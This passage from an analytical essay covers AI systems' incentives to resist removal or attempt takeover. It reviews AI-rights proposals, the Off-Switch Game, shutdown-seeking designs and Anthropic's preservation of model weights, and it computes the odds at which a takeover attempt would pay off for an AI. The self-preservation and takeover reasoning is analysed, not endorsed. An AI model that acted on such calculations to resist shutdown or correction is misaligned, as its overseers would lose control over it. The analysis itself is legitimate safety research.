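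The total of 1,667 exchanges ignores discounting, the lower value of later rewards. Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but it can prevent the total from reaching 5,000. If each exchange is worth 0.999 times the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. A risk of removal has the same effect. An AI that doesn't otherwise discount would prefer trade only if the risk were below 0.06 per cent per exchange, which is possible because exchanges could be very frequent. A fixed removal date is worse, because near the end there is too little trade left to deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no predetermined last round, and a plan to delete the AI after victory would create one.

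*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* objects that the gains from trade with humans disappear as the AI stops depending on them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an extremely powerful AI, but expect human labour to stay valuable for longer than many people think. An AI short of chips might pay people for work that would otherwise use chips, even if it could do the work better itself. An AI short of energy, which people also need, might prefer to let them starve. The mutualism paper adds that human work must be worth more to the AI than the resources people need.

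Another worry is that AIs would use their wealth to gain power. Salib and Goldstein answer that AIs strong enough to threaten humans would attack anyway if they had no rights, and that rights can come with duties. They would not grant AIs the rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. They would grant the basic rights early, while humans could still dominate AIs, because giving up that advantage would show that humans were sincere.

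Rights granted to AIs early might be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to override them if AIs did something frightening. This makes the policy safer for humans but weakens it as a commitment, since an AI could not be sure of keeping its rights if another AI caused a scare.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) warns that if AIs had full humanlike rights, deleting one could count as murder and testing it for safety could violate its rights. This objection has less force against Salib and Goldstein's narrower package than against broader proposals. *Against Coercion* (2026), for example, would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs. Under such a law, A could not legally remove the AI, and the AI might be free to keep working for B.

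Salib and Goldstein mainly model people and companies inside a state, where courts have power over them. A government that had just won a decisive advantage might control the courts. Legal rights are therefore more likely to restrain an AI company than to restrain a victorious state, unless A's institutions remain independent of its rulers.

### An AI that accepts removal

If A can't credibly promise to keep the AI, developers might build one that has no reason to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, propose the plan and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off.

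Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human stops only harmful plans, the average is 5. The robot therefore gains by leaving the off switch working, because it learns from the human's choice whether the plan is harmful.

The robot gains from waiting only if it is uncertain about its plan and the human is reasonably competent. A robot certain that its plan was worth 2 would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose if the human might stop the plan by mistake. In the example, if the human chose wrongly more than 37.5 per cent of the time, the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

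An AI of this kind that served only A would treat A's decision to delete it as evidence that deletion was good for A. But a shared AI may also serve B, and A's decision is little evidence of what is good for B. If removal made A better off by 2 and B worse off by 5, an AI that cared equally about both would have a reason to object, even if A had chosen wisely. The game has only one human, and the paper leaves the effect of adding a second to future work.

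*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a stranger design, also explored by other researchers, in which the AI's main goal is to be shut down. Useful work could be its second goal or a condition for being shut down. Removal after victory would then be the AI's reward, and A could credibly promise it if A wanted to delete the AI anyway. If A preferred exclusion, it would break its promise by keeping the AI running, and the commitment problem would return.

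Conitzer is clear that the idea is not foolproof. His informal safety argument assumes that

- developers identify every dangerous ability in advance
- capability rises in small enough steps for a weaker AI to give warning
- the AI really does choose a prompt and harmless shutdown
- people then stop building stronger AIs.

The last assumption is doubtful in a race, where A and B would each be tempted to restart the work. The third is also hard to satisfy, because an AI that wanted above all to be shut down might cause harm to bring that about. Even if the AI shut down without causing harm, losing it could hurt A if A had come to depend on it.

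### Retiring a model without deleting it

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. One of the company's reasons was the risk that models would misbehave to avoid shutdown. It also cited users' attachment to particular models, research on older models and the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences.

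Retirement in this sense ends public access to a model, which saves the cost of running it. Unlike removal, it is reversible, because Anthropic still has the weights. Anthropic interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but it has not promised to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked the company to standardise the process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) reports that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

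Storing an AI instead of deleting it could reduce its motive to resist. Suppose an AI facing certain shutdown after the current period expects a later restart worth 30 to it today. In Saklakov's model, the value of cooperating rises from 1 to 31, and a free attempt at takeover would need at least a 31 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 1 per cent. In the earlier model of A's choice, storing one encrypted copy instead of deleting everything left A only 0.03 worse off, so storage might avoid a fight at little loss to A.

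The AI would still have to believe that A would keep the copy. Anthropic's promise is fairly easy to believe because storage is cheap and the company has little to gain from deletion. But if A wins and fears that B will steal the copy, A will most want to destroy the same copy that reassures the AI. Storage also reassures only an AI that wants to run again, and an AI that aims to be shut down for good could see a stored copy as a broken promise.
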